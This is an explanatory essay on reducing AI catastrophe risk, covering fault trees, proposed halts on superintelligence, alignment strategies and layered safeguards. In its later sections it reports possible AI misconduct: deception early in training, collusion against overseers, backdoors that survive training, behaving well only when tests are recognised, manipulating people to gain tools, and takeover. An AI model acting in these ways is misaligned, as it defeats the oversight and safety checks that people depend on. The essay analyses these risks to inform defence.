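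The five routes in the example also share causes. Rapid progress in AI could make several of them more likely at once, and a government weakened by one crisis would deal badly with the next. If the five chances stay as they are, the total risk must be between 3% and 7.1%, however the routes are linked. It would be 3% if the other four catastrophes only ever happened in cases where people also lost control of AI. It would reach 7.1%, the sum of the five chances, if no two catastrophes ever happened together.

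Dependence between routes could therefore cut the total risk by more than half, but it can't make the launch ban much more effective. Unless the ban changes behaviour on other routes, it helps only in cases where AI would have launched a weapon directly, so it can lower the total by at most 0.1 percentage points. If all those cases also involved loss of control, the ban wouldn't lower the total at all.

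The probabilities are a more serious weakness. An insurer can compare a model of flood risk with records of past floods, but nobody can do that for AI catastrophes. Jackson and colleagues note that the events that would validate such a model are the ones it is meant to prevent. Barrett and Baum left probabilities out of their fault tree because they considered many of them too uncertain.

A list of routes is also likely to be incomplete, because a fault tree contains only the faults its maker considers realistic. Engineers needed just three trees for the Minuteman missile, covering a mistaken launch by the system, an accidental ignition of the motor and a faulty launch. Stamatelatos and colleagues say these gave a complete overview of a complex system. But a missile is one machine with a known design, while general-purpose AI can contribute to harm in ways nobody has thought of. If any route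 is missing, the true total risk is higher than the calculated one, and the launch ban's share of it is smaller. Fault trees also treat each event as either happening or not, which suits a missile launch better than a slow loss of human influence over many years.

These are good reasons to distrust a figure like 6.92%, but not to stop calculating. Early in the Apollo programme, the estimated chance of sending astronauts to the Moon and returning them safely was unacceptably low. According to Stamatelatos and colleagues, this discouraged NASA from further quantitative risk analysis until after the Challenger space shuttle accident in 1986.

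Rough numbers can still show which measures matter most. Jackson and colleagues point out that two models may give very different estimates of the expected damage and still rank the possible measures in the same order. In the invented example, dividing all five chances by ten would greatly lower the total, but halving the chance of every route would still do far more than the launch ban. The ban would do more only if direct AI launch were about 70 times as likely as the example assumes and the other chances stayed the same. Someone might have reason to believe that, perhaps from secret knowledge of a state's command system, and could then say which figure they would change and why.

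A ranking of measures is enough to decide where to spend the next dollar. It can't show that the remaining risk is below an agreed level, because even the best measure on the list might leave far too much danger. Showing that requires absolute figures, and a calculation that omits routes will underestimate the risk.

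## Could one early measure block every route?

One safeguard can rule out a catastrophe only if it breaks every cut set, and the simplest way to do that is to act on a step that all the routes share. A safeguard that acts early on such a step is an upstream measure. An AI-assisted pandemic, an attack on infrastructure, an AI takeover and a slow loss of human influence all start with a highly capable AI system. People who hope for a single safeguard therefore usually focus on how developers build such systems, or whether they build them at all.

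### A smaller case: removing the weapons

Nuclear war gives a simple example of a shared step. Parke, writing in Project Syndicate, argues that regulating the new risks technology brings to nuclear weapons "will never be enough" and that governments should eliminate the weapons. She wants every government to join the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons and nuclear states to immediately stop modernising their arsenals, even when the stated purpose is protection from cyberattacks.

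A launch ban closes one nuclear route, but nuclear disarmament would close them all, because each requires a weapon. If nobody had nuclear weapons, a false alarm or a forged recording could still cause a crisis, but not a nuclear war. In the invented example with five routes, a perfect launch ban lowered the total risk from 6.92% to 6.83%. Disarmament would also close the route through human decisions, lowering the total to 5.89%. It would also prevent nuclear wars in which AI played no part, though the example doesn't count those. The three routes that don't involve nuclear weapons would remain open.

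The nine governments with nuclear weapons believe they need them to deter attack, and none has joined the treaty. Getting to zero could also be dangerous, because small arsenals are easier to find and destroy, and AI may make that easier still. Parke bases her case for disarmament on the danger of keeping the weapons. Even a regional nuclear war, she writes, would kill hundreds of thousands of people directly, and its effects on the climate would threaten billions with starvation.

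Nuclear disarmament is one aim, but achieving it would take several instruments (rules, devices and institutions). States would have to dismantle warheads, let inspectors confirm it, account for uranium and plutonium, and agree on what to do if someone started to rebuild. Proposals to stop dangerous AI at its source also have one aim and need several instruments.

### Halting superintelligence

The most ambitious early measure is a halt to building superintelligence, AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty for this purpose from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit known for its warnings about AI takeover.

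They argue that developers are not on track to make such a system safe. Training automatically adjusts billions or trillions of numbers inside a model, and nobody can read the model's goals from those numbers or set the goals by hand. Developers still can't prevent much simpler failures, such as users talking a model into giving answers it should refuse. If a system could permanently disempower people, developers would have no chance to learn from a mistake. Scher and colleagues note that many experts put the chance of human extinction from AI at around 10%, and that other industries accept strict controls for risks hundreds of times less likely.

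The draft treaty would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations, a computer's basic calculations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and smaller runs would need no permission. The upper limit is deliberately low. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025, took about four times as many operations. Owners would also have to use a monitored facility to house any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025.

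The limit on chips supports the limit on training. Sixteen H100s can perform at most about 1.58 × 10¹⁶ operations per second, so the time they would need to reach the banned level is

10²⁴ / (1.58 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 6.3 × 10⁷ seconds

or about two years without a pause. But better algorithms would weaken this protection. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third every year. After four years it would be one eighty-first, and the same small group of chips could do in nine days what once took two years. They therefore want to ban research that makes general AI more capable, although they consider restricting research a bad idea in most circumstances.

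The main objection is that governments won't agree to a halt, and that a halt observed by only some of them would achieve little. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A halt by the United States and China that nobody enforced elsewhere might last a couple of years. President Trump told the UN in September 2026 that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

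Scher and colleagues reply that a superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone, including the country that built it, so leaders who understood the danger would want to stop. This works only if leaders are persuaded of the danger. A president who thought the risk was 1% and the prize was world dominance might well decide to race. But warnings are getting more urgent. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano now thinks an AI takeover could come within six to 12 months. Christiano wants a pause until alignment and security are much better. If he is right, governments have very little time to build the inspection system that a halt requires.

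### Why not build many defences instead?

Scher and colleagues don't expect society to manage superintelligence by adapting to it, as it does with most dangerous technologies. They argue that some technologies, perhaps including biological weapons, take far fewer resources to attack with than to defend against. In other cases defence may eventually win but come too late, as when AI can break into essential computer systems before anyone has used AI to secure them. A superintelligence might also invent attacks that nobody has prepared for, such as new methods of psychological manipulation. Scher and colleagues think it overwhelmingly likely that at least one new technology will be both catastrophic and too hard to defend against.

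A catastrophe could happen if even one kind of attack lacked an adequate defence. Suppose superintelligence made 20 new kinds of attack possible, and society had an independent 95% chance of finding an adequate defence against each. The chance of finding all 20 defences would be 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, so society would probably be left without a defence against at least one attack, despite good odds against each. A halt would stop anyone from using a superintelligence to invent these attacks.

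Placing several safeguards on the same route raises a similar worry. People would design the tests, monitors and shutdown controls, and a system smarter than its designers might find a way past all of them that no designer had imagined. Scher and colleagues also doubt that developers could control a misaligned system well enough to get useful work from it safely, or could be justifiably confident that they had succeeded.

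This reasoning is much more convincing for a system far beyond human ability than for one about as capable as a skilled person. Imperfect layers have a fair chance of catching the weaker system, and each failed attempt would teach its developers something. The strength of the argument against layered defences therefore depends on how fast AI moves from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If that took a decade, developers could learn from many small failures, but if it took a few months, they might see none before a catastrophic one.

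### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a national version of the halt in September 2026. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would permanently prohibit systems that exceed human cognitive ability or could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. An earlier summary by Sanders's Senate office, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, also covered systems that only match human ability across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so.

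The bill would also pause the development of advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. After that, companies would have to submit their plans before development and get approval before public release. Penalties would reach 20 years in prison in some cases, according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026). Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, but Cappelletti considered it unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress, and it has not become law.

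The bill's most disputed part covers six "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which it treats as possible steps towards superintelligence. They include the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to get around restrictions to hack into computers. The bill would ban anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of them.

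Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) objects that the ban would outlaw models already in use. The sponsors themselves said in a press release that current models can hack into computers and automate research. The criminal penalties would apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones. Casar says the bill would not pause all AI, and he has spoken hopefully of medical breakthroughs. That does not answer the objection, since the same general-purpose model may help with medicine and also be able to deceive people.

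Yet the precursor traits also give the bill most of its coverage. A ban on superintelligence alone would not stop people from using weaker models to design a pathogen or attack a power grid. The weapons trait covers the first, and the hacking trait the second. If Congress removed the traits to protect existing products, the law would be easier to obey but would block fewer routes.

Banning traits is also difficult in practice because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. For this reason, Scher and colleagues chose to count training operations, though they would have preferred to limit what a model can do. Under the Act, a developer acting in good faith might discover a forbidden trait only after creating the model.

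Casar has since proposed a narrower bill against recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that repeatedly designs and builds better AI, and he thinks some Republicans might support it. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan doubts that superintelligence is close, but he too considers a fully closed loop, with no people involved, a better target for regulation than superintelligence or computing power. He argues that people still do the parts of research that are hard to specify as tasks, which gives them many chances to check what AI is doing. A closed loop would remove those chances. Congress would have to define how much human involvement keeps the loop open, a problem much like defining "human control" in a launch ban. The rule would also cover only how developers make new models, so it would do nothing about an attacker who used an existing one.

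### A dependable solution to alignment

Alignment research tries to make AI systems reliably act as people intend. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, describe an older view in which researchers hoped to find one extremely dependable technique. If such a technique left a system with no aim to deceive its developers or escape from them, the system would not test the monitors and locks around it, so weaknesses in those safeguards would matter much less.

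A well-aligned superintelligence might also help solve other problems, such as detecting outbreaks or repairing software. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) consider which challenges people could leave to such a system. Besides takeover, their list includes new destructive technologies and ways for a few people to concentrate power. Some challenges arise early, and some opportunities to act close early, so a superintelligence that arrived later could not help with them.

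Dung and Mai doubt that any one technique will be dependable enough. They cite an experiment in which researchers gave a model a "backdoor" that made it misbehave whenever its instructions contained a certain trigger. Several standard training methods, used together, failed to remove it. They add that every technique relies on code that fallible people write and on machines that can break down.

The failures of present methods don't prove that a better one is impossible, but developers would need to know that it had worked before relying on it. The most informative test would be to observe a system that really could take over, which nobody could do safely. Some companies hope to have AI do much of the alignment research. Scher and colleagues object that early systems may not be able to solve the problem quickly, while systems capable enough to solve it would already be dangerous if misaligned.

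Even a perfect solution to alignment would leave several routes to catastrophe open. If alignment means that a system does what its owner wants, an aligned system owned by a terrorist would help the terrorist. Scher and colleagues fear that one to ten people could control an aligned superintelligence and might make their power permanent. Developers could instead build a system that refuses to harm humanity, no matter who gives the orders. That would prevent misuse of that system, but not of a rival's system built without the same care.

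Alignment would not prevent honest mistakes either. As far as anyone has reported, the chatbot that misidentified the cargo of the Chinese ship had no hidden aims and was just wrong. Alignment also would not prevent a slow loss of human influence, which could happen even if every system obeyed its instructions.

Whether alignment would count as one measure depends largely on how the solution affects models' performance. If it made models better at their tasks, companies would adopt it voluntarily. If it made them slower or less capable, some developers would skip it, and governments would need laws, inspections and penalties to make every developer use it.

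### Building systems that don't pursue goals

A third proposal avoids having to choose an AI system's goals by giving it none. In 2025 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed Scientist AI, which would explain the world and answer questions but would not act to bring anything about. Dung and Mai describe its two parts. A world model generates theories that could explain what people have observed, and an inference engine uses those theories to answer questions and indicates how uncertain each answer is.

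Its designers want to train it from scratch to approximate Bayesian reasoning, which gives each theory a weight according to how plausible it was beforehand and how well it fits the evidence. The probability of an answer is then an average over the theories:

P(answer | evidence) = Σ P(answer | theory) × P(theory | evidence)

Suppose there are only two theories about a new drug. The first has a weight of 70% and implies a 90% chance that the drug works, while the second has a weight of 30% and implies a 20% chance. The system should answer 69%, since 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69. It would gain nothing from having a particular answer accepted, because it would not be trying to achieve anything.

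The case for Scientist AI is that deception and power-seeking are dangers of agents, systems that plan and act to reach goals. More money, computing power and freedom from interference make almost any goal easier to reach. A system without goals would have no reason to seek these things, however intelligent it became. It could still speed up scientific research and monitor other AI systems, for instance by estimating the chance that an agent's next action would cause harm.

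Dung and Mai find the idea promising but list several weaknesses:

- For the foreseeable future, such a system would probably be much less capable than ordinary models, so companies would have a strong incentive not to use it.
- Goals and planning might emerge in any sufficiently capable system, whether or not its designers wanted them.
- A superintelligent question-answerer might manipulate people into giving it tools it was not meant to have.
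- People could misuse its answers.

Someone could also turn the question-answering system into an agent by connecting it to a short program. The program could repeatedly query the system for the action most likely to make the program's owner rich, then carry out that action. The combination would behave as if it had a goal, even though the question-answering system had none.

Dung and Mai suggest that a well-funded public project could develop Scientist AI, since it would be under less commercial pressure than a company. That would address the first weakness for one project, but other developers could keep building agents. Non-agentic systems could be the single safeguard against takeover only if governments banned agents everywhere, which would require much the same inspections as a halt. Using Scientist AI to supervise agents is easier to imagine, but it would then be one safeguard among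 several.

The proposal also does little about harmful answers to ordinary questions. If the analyst had asked a Scientist AI about the Chinese ship's cargo, the AI might have attached a low probability to its answer. That would have been a real improvement, but only if the analyst had copied the probability into the report.

### One aim, many instruments

The MIRI treaty contains many measures, and each leaves a gap that others have to fill, even though the halt sounds more like a single measure than the other proposals do.

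| Instrument | What it would do | What could get past it alone |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on training | Forbid the largest training runs | Better algorithms that need fewer operations |
| Chip tracking | Locate existing chips and follow new ones from the factory | A forbidden program on a chip whose location everyone knows |
| Inspection of chip use | Check what known chips are computing | Chips that inspectors don't know about |
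| Limits on research | Slow the discovery of more efficient methods | A secret project that uses methods already known |
| Enforcement | Put pressure on countries that refuse to join or break the rules | A violation that nobody detects |
| Rules for existing models | Limit further training and, if necessary, use | Copies already outside anyone's control |

An early measure would itself be complicated. Governments would look for existing chips using sales records, electricity use, intelligence work and whistleblower reports. They would police research by interviewing the thousands or tens of thousands of people with the relevant skills. Enforcement would begin with diplomacy and sanctions, and could escalate to other ways of disrupting a forbidden project. Scher and colleagues expect governments to divide this work among several agreements. Nuclear arms control developed that way, with separate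 treaties that set up an inspection agency, limited the spread of weapons and cut existing arsenals.

The American bill also combines a ban, a pause, a licensing system, a new department and instructions to negotiate abroad. Sanders had already introduced a separate bill in March 2026, the U.S. Senate's *To impose a moratorium on the construction of new data centers* (2026), which would stop construction until Congress passes laws to protect the public from AI.

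Having many instruments doesn't automatically make a halt more reliable, because it can fail if any one of them fails. If a halt needed six instruments to work, and each had an independent 90% chance of working, the halt would have only a 53% chance of holding. Some instruments do overlap. For example, a whistleblower may reveal a hidden data centre that the sales records missed. So a well-designed halt would itself depend on defence in depth, at least for detecting violations.

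The treaty's rules for existing models may be its most outdated part. It focuses on training new models and mostly lets people use the ones they have. Scher and colleagues warned in 2025 that this would not be enough once AI could substantially automate its own development, because governments would then also have to control how people run models. AI may be close to that point. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* cites an Anthropic report that AI was completing 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026 with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier.

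Advanced AI could also help a government cheat on a halt. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that it may be very difficult to build verification that highly capable AI cannot defeat. A halt is therefore easier to verify if it starts before such AI exists.

Because the halt would leave people free to use existing models, it would also close fewer routes. Today's models may already be good enough to help novices make biological weapons or to bring about a slow loss of human influence. Scher and colleagues accept that a halt is aimed mainly at misaligned superintelligence, and write that humanity could probably survive the other dangers. That may be a good reason to put superintelligence first, but a catastrophe that killed ten million people would still meet the threshold of millions of deaths, even though humanity would survive it. Governments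 could lower the limits until they covered those dangers too, but people would then have to give up more of the AI they already use.

### If the halt fails

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their treaty might fail, perhaps because a country outside it built a superintelligence or a member did so in secret. It would also let existing chips stay in use, which makes it easier to accept but means that a country that broke the agreement could move quickly. If governments instead destroyed the chips and the factories that make them, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild, which would give others more time to intervene.

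Even the Non-Proliferation Treaty, one of the more successful arms control agreements, has not fully stopped the spread of nuclear weapons. Scher and colleagues note that it generally gets credit for keeping the number of nuclear states down, but India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons without joining it, and North Korea did so after leaving. Four exceptions in more than half a century is a respectable record for nuclear weapons, but if one misaligned superintelligence could end humanity, a measure meant to prevent it would have to work every time.

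How much risk a halt leaves depends partly on whether there is a fallback if it fails. Scher and colleagues start from a 10% chance of extinction. Suppose, for illustration, that the halt has a 30% chance of failing. If failure returns the world to the original 10% risk, the overall risk is 3%. If people have used the extra time to build other safeguards that halve the danger, it is 1.5%. If the halt has instead driven development into a hurried secret project that is twice as dangerous, it is 6%. The halt reduces the risk in all three cases, but the third leaves four times as much risk as the second.

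The halt could bring the risk down to one in 10,000 by itself only if its chance of failure were at most one in 1,000. Nobody has grounds to be that confident in an agreement among rival governments.

MIRI's plan treats the halt as a temporary measure that gains time for building the other safeguards. Scher and colleagues want it to last, possibly for decades, until researchers have a long record of solving alignment problems and governments have strong controls on misuse. Governments might then permit a single, globally monitored project to proceed with caution. The draft allows exceptions for safety evaluations but otherwise keeps models well below superintelligence, so researchers would have to develop their methods on weaker models without knowing whether those methods would still work on a much stronger one.

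## How do layered safeguards work, and when do they fail together?

MIRI's plan for a halt, like most plans for AI safety, relies on several imperfect safeguards working together. Defence in depth places such safeguards one behind another. It can make a very reliable system out of mediocre parts or add almost nothing, depending mainly on whether the safeguards fail for the same reasons.

### Five levels and a flood

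Nuclear engineers at first relied on physical barriers between radioactive material and the outside world. An accident could damage the barriers, so engineers added levels of equipment and procedures to protect them. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) now uses five levels. According to Yllera's *Assessment of Defence in Depth* (2017), the IAEA first described them in 1988, after the Chernobyl disaster. The IAEA's *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996) gives the purpose of each.

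| Level | Purpose | Main means |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prevent failures and abnormal operation | Cautious design, high-quality construction and operation |
| 2 | Detect failures and control abnormal operation | Control, protection and surveillance systems |
| 3 | Control the accidents that designers planned for | Built-in safety systems and accident procedures |
| 4 | Keep a severe accident from getting worse | Additional equipment and accident management |
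| 5 | Protect people after a large release of radioactive material | Emergency response outside the plant |

Each level comes into play when the one before it fails. Prevention has priority because a plant behaves more predictably in its normal state than outside it. The IAEA also says that an operator may not keep running a plant with one element of its defences missing just because the others still work. The IAEA's *Assessment of Defence in Depth for Nuclear Power Plants* (2024) still uses the same five levels.

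The IAEA calls the independence of the levels "a key element". A fire, flood or earthquake can both start an accident and disable the equipment for dealing with it. This is a common-cause failure, in which one event or condition defeats several safeguards at once.

Safeguards that look separate can fail together if they share a weakness. Ee, O'Brien and colleagues (2023) discuss one example, the Fukushima Daiichi disaster of 2011, in *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks*. The plant could draw electricity from external power lines, emergency generators or backup batteries. An earthquake cut off the external power, and the tsunami that followed knocked out emergency generators and several of the batteries, because both were vulnerable to water. The owner could have protected some of them by waterproofing them or moving them to higher ground.

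Ee and colleagues also describe a narrower escape. In January 1961 an American bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and released two nuclear bombs, one of which began its detonation process. The fall disengaged one of that bomb's four safety mechanisms and the break-up of the aircraft made two more useless, so a single low-voltage switch prevented the explosion. Ee and colleagues use the accident to warn against relying on only a handful of layers. It also shows that layers can fail from a shared cause, since one accident defeated three of the four.

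### Slices with holes

Defence in depth is usually pictured as a stack of Swiss cheese slices, a model that the psychologist James Reason proposed in 1990, according to *Patient safety in dentistry*. Each slice is a safeguard, and its holes are the safeguard's weaknesses. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* explains that the holes open and close at random, and that harm occurs when they happen to line up across all the slices.

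*How Metaphors of Organizational Accidents and Their Graphical Representations* divides the holes into active failures, which are errors or violations by the people doing the work, and latent failures, such as a bad management decision or a flawed design. In an AI company, a reviewer who misjudges a suspicious conversation commits an active failure, while managers who allow only two days for testing a new model create a latent one. Latent failures are a greater threat to a stack of safeguards, because the same hurry that shortens the tests may also leave the filters half-finished and the monitoring team understaffed.

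The picture suits accidents better than attacks, because it assumes the holes line up by chance. The *Second Key Update* to the 2025 International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) says that sophisticated attackers could still bypass models' safeguards about half the time with ten attempts.

### How AI developers use layers

The first edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) uses infectious disease to explain the case for layered safeguards. Vaccines, masks and hand-washing all fail sometimes, but together they can substantially reduce the risk of infection. In Bengio and colleagues' account of how this applies to AI, developers first train a model to avoid harmful behaviour, then build filters into the product to catch dangerous requests and answers, and monitor how people use it after release. The last layer is society's ability to resist harm and recover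 from it.

AI companies have largely accepted defence in depth. Dung and Mai note that OpenAI lists it among the core principles of its safety work and that Google DeepMind cites it in its plans against misuse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of a system that combines a safety-trained model with input filters, output filters and content monitors.

The layers furthest from the model have recently gained importance. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) sets out a research agenda shared by more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. The previous year's agenda covered risk assessment, safe development and control after release. The new one adds societal resilience as a fourth area, because growing numbers of misuse and malfunction incidents had shown that prevention was not enough.

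Yet the *International AI Safety Report* of 2025 warns that methods like defence in depth are "unlikely to be sufficient on their own". It says they focus on accidents, malfunctions and malicious use, and generally can't manage more complex systemic risks, which arise from AI's wider effects on society and the economy. The 2026 edition says more mildly that layers may play a smaller role in managing such risks.

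More filters would not help against a risk such as a slow loss of human influence, which involves no single harmful answer that a filter could block. Better engineering of the layers won't remove this gap in coverage. For the risks that layers do address, the main uncertainty is how much protection each extra layer adds.

### What a layer is worth

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) contains the complaint that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth". Its own calculation starts from the simplest case. If the layers fail independently, and layer 1 misses a danger with probability m1, layer 2 with probability m2 and so on, the chance that all n layers miss it is

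m1 × m2 × ... × mn

Dung and Mai use this formula to compare one good safeguard with many poor ones. A single safeguard that fails 1% of the time leaves a 1% risk. Ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time are individually ten times worse, but if they are independent, the chance that all ten fail together is

0.1¹⁰ = 0.0000000001

or one in ten billion. If the ten are perfectly correlated, so that whenever one fails the others do too, the chance is still 10%. The last nine safeguards have added nothing.

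Real safeguards usually lie somewhere between these extremes. Reliability engineers often describe the middle ground with the beta-factor model. Let q be the chance that any one layer fails, and let β (beta) be the share of those failures that come from a cause common to all the layers. The chance that all n layers fail is then about

βq + ((1 − β)q)ⁿ

Here βq is the chance that a common cause defeats every layer at once. The rest of the formula is the chance that every layer fails separately, for a reason of its own. With ten layers, q = 0.1 and β = 0.1, this gives

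0.1 × 0.1 + (0.9 × 0.1)¹⁰ ≈ 0.01

or about 1%. Ten layers that share only a tenth of their failures are therefore no better than one layer that fails 1% of the time. The table shows how the result changes with the number of layers and the share of common failures, when each layer fails 10% of the time.

| Layers | No common causes (β = 0) | β = 0.01 | β = 0.1 | Only common causes (β = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
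| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.08% | 1.81% | 10% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 0.20% | 1.07% | 10% |
| 10 | 0.00000001% | 0.10% | 1.00% | 10% |

When β is 0.1, the second layer helps a lot and the third is useful, but the next seven together lower the risk only from 1.07% to 1.00%. Adding more layers can never bring the risk below βq. A developer with three layers would lower the risk far more by reducing β to 0.01, which brings it to 0.20% with the same three layers.

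Suppose people send a popular model 10,000 dangerous requests a day. Ten fully independent layers would let one through about every 2,700 years. With β at 0.1, they would let through an average of 100 a day. These failures might come in clusters, with none for months and then many in the week when the common cause appears.

The model is crude because it assumes that a common cause defeats every layer, while a real one may defeat only four out of ten. Nobody has a good estimate of β for AI either. Engineers can estimate it for pumps and valves by counting failures in similar equipment over many years, but AI companies have no comparable record, and they usually replace an AI model before one could accumulate. The value of 0.1 is therefore only an illustration. Still, the claim that ten AI safeguards are fully independent would need very strong evidence, because even a 1% share of common failures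 makes the risk ten million times higher than the figure obtained by simple multiplication.

### Seven methods and seven ways to fail

Even without measurements, one can ask which conditions would make several safeguards fail together. Dung and Mai did this for seven alignment methods in an analysis published in October 2025. As far as they knew, it was the first systematic one.

Three of the methods adjust a model through feedback. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, and training makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), another AI system does some or all of the rating, following principles that people have written. Weak-to-strong generalisation uses a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model, in the hope that the model will learn to do better than its supervisor. Experiments have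 found this effect on some tasks but not all.

The other four are less conventional. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge, and training rewards the winner, on the assumption that truth is easier to defend than falsehood. In iterated amplification, a person splits a hard task into easier pieces for weak AI systems, trains a stronger system on the combined result, and repeats the process. Representation engineering finds and changes patterns of activity inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty. The last is Scientist AI, the proposed question-answering system without goals.

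Dung and Mai then asked whether each method could fail under any of seven conditions:

- High cost: a method may reduce performance so much that developers skip it. Dung and Mai call this cost a safety tax.
- Extreme or sudden progress: a method may work only up to a certain level of ability, or only while AI improves gradually.
- Early deception: a system may begin, early in training, to pretend that it shares its developer's aims.
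- Collusion: AI systems may cooperate against the people who use one of them to check another.
- Emergent misalignment: training on a narrow bad habit, such as writing insecure code, can make a model misbehave on many unrelated subjects.
- Difficult judging: feedback becomes less reliable if assessing a piece of work is about as hard as producing it.
- Dangerous generalisation: a system may behave well in situations like those in its training, but differently elsewhere.

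The next table gives their answers. "Yes" means that the condition could make the method fail.

| Method | High cost | Extreme or sudden progress | Early deception | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Difficult judging | Dangerous generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| RLAIF | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Weak-to-strong generalisation | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
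| Debate | Unclear | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Representation engineering | No | No | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Scientist AI | Yes | Unclear | No | Unclear | No | No | No |
| Iterated amplification | Yes | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |

The three feedback methods are cheap, and they share almost all their weaknesses. Their rows in the table differ only because RLHF does not use one AI system to judge another, so there is no AI judge to collude with. All three adjust a model that has already gained most of its abilities from earlier training, and all three need someone or something that can recognise good answers. A developer who used them together would nominally have three layers, but a model that learned to deceive early in training could defeat all of them.

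Scientist AI and iterated amplification avoid most of these weaknesses but cost too much, at least for a company that fears falling behind its rivals. Iterated amplification is expensive because a person has to split up every task.

Dung and Mai's most hopeful finding is that if developers could use debate and representation engineering together, at least one would still work under almost every condition in the table. Mathematical results suggest that, under idealised assumptions, an honest debater can win even against a much stronger opponent, so successful debate could expose a deceptive system. However, debate needs a human judge who can follow the argument, and Dung and Mai doubt that people could judge a debate between superintelligent systems any better than gorillas could judge one between humans. Representation engineering avoids this problem because it does not need such a judge,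 but it offers weaker protection against deception. Developers apply it after a model has gained its abilities, and a model that was already deceptive might trick them.

The exception is dangerous generalisation, which threatens both debate and representation engineering. Debate assumes that a system trained to be honest will stay honest in new situations, and representation engineering might teach a model to hide deception better instead of giving it up. The cost column differs from the others because a second layer can compensate when the first is deceived, but it can't make an expensive method cheaper. A method that developers leave out provides no protection.

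As far as Dung and Mai knew, nobody had shown that debate could be part of a highly capable general-purpose system. Debate's designers also assume that a system learns its abilities and its good behaviour in the same process, while companies now mostly teach the abilities first. Some of the seven methods might therefore be impossible to combine, although a developer could keep one in reserve and switch to it if the usual methods stopped working.

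### How much weight the table can bear

The whole table is Dung and Mai's judgement, which they call "highly exploratory and uncertain". They ran no experiment and measured no correlations. Two methods marked "Yes" in the same column might still fail at different times, since a deceptive model could fool human raters but not the people examining its internal activity. The table lists possible common causes of failure but doesn't show how likely or strong they are.

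The text and the table also disagree in places. The text says that iterated amplification may be prone to deception and to collusion among the systems working on different parts of a task, but the table rates it safe from both. The text concludes that extreme or sudden progress could make Scientist AI fail, while the table leaves this unclear. In the text, Dung and Mai treat early deception as the only weakness of representation engineering, but the table also lists dangerous generalisation.

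These differences affect some conclusions more than others. If the text is right about iterated amplification, the method has four weaknesses instead of two and looks much less attractive. If the discussion is right about representation engineering, combining it with debate would leave no gap, but the argument that representation engineering may teach models to hide deception supports the table. The finding that the three cheap methods share most of their weaknesses is the most secure, because none of the disagreements concerns those methods.

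Dung and Mai also left out tests, monitoring and government controls. They expect these safeguards to be valuable additions because they work so differently from alignment training. Including them might make the layers more independent of one another than the table suggests, unless the added safeguards shared weaknesses of their own.

### Signs of common causes in 2026

Dangerous generalisation threatens six of the seven methods in the table. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., May 2026) reports evidence about it from experiments on older versions of Claude, Anthropic's family of AI models. Training a model directly on cases like those in a test improved its score on that test but not its results in separate audits. A developer who relied on the test alone would have believed that the layer had become stronger.

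Other training carried over better. When Kutasov and colleagues trained a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas, the model's own misbehaviour fell to about zero in a test of fictional dilemmas. Training on stories of AI systems behaving well also helped, as did training on documents about Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Poor generalisation can therefore be avoided, but it remains common. In December, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". He added that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

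Safeguards might also fail together if a model can recognise tests. Tests are themselves a safeguard, and developers also use them to decide how strong the other safeguards need to be. A model that behaved well only when it recognised a test could therefore weaken several layers, because its developer might see no reason to watch it closely after release. Casper and Mindermann describe such behaviour as a major challenge to safety testing in practice.

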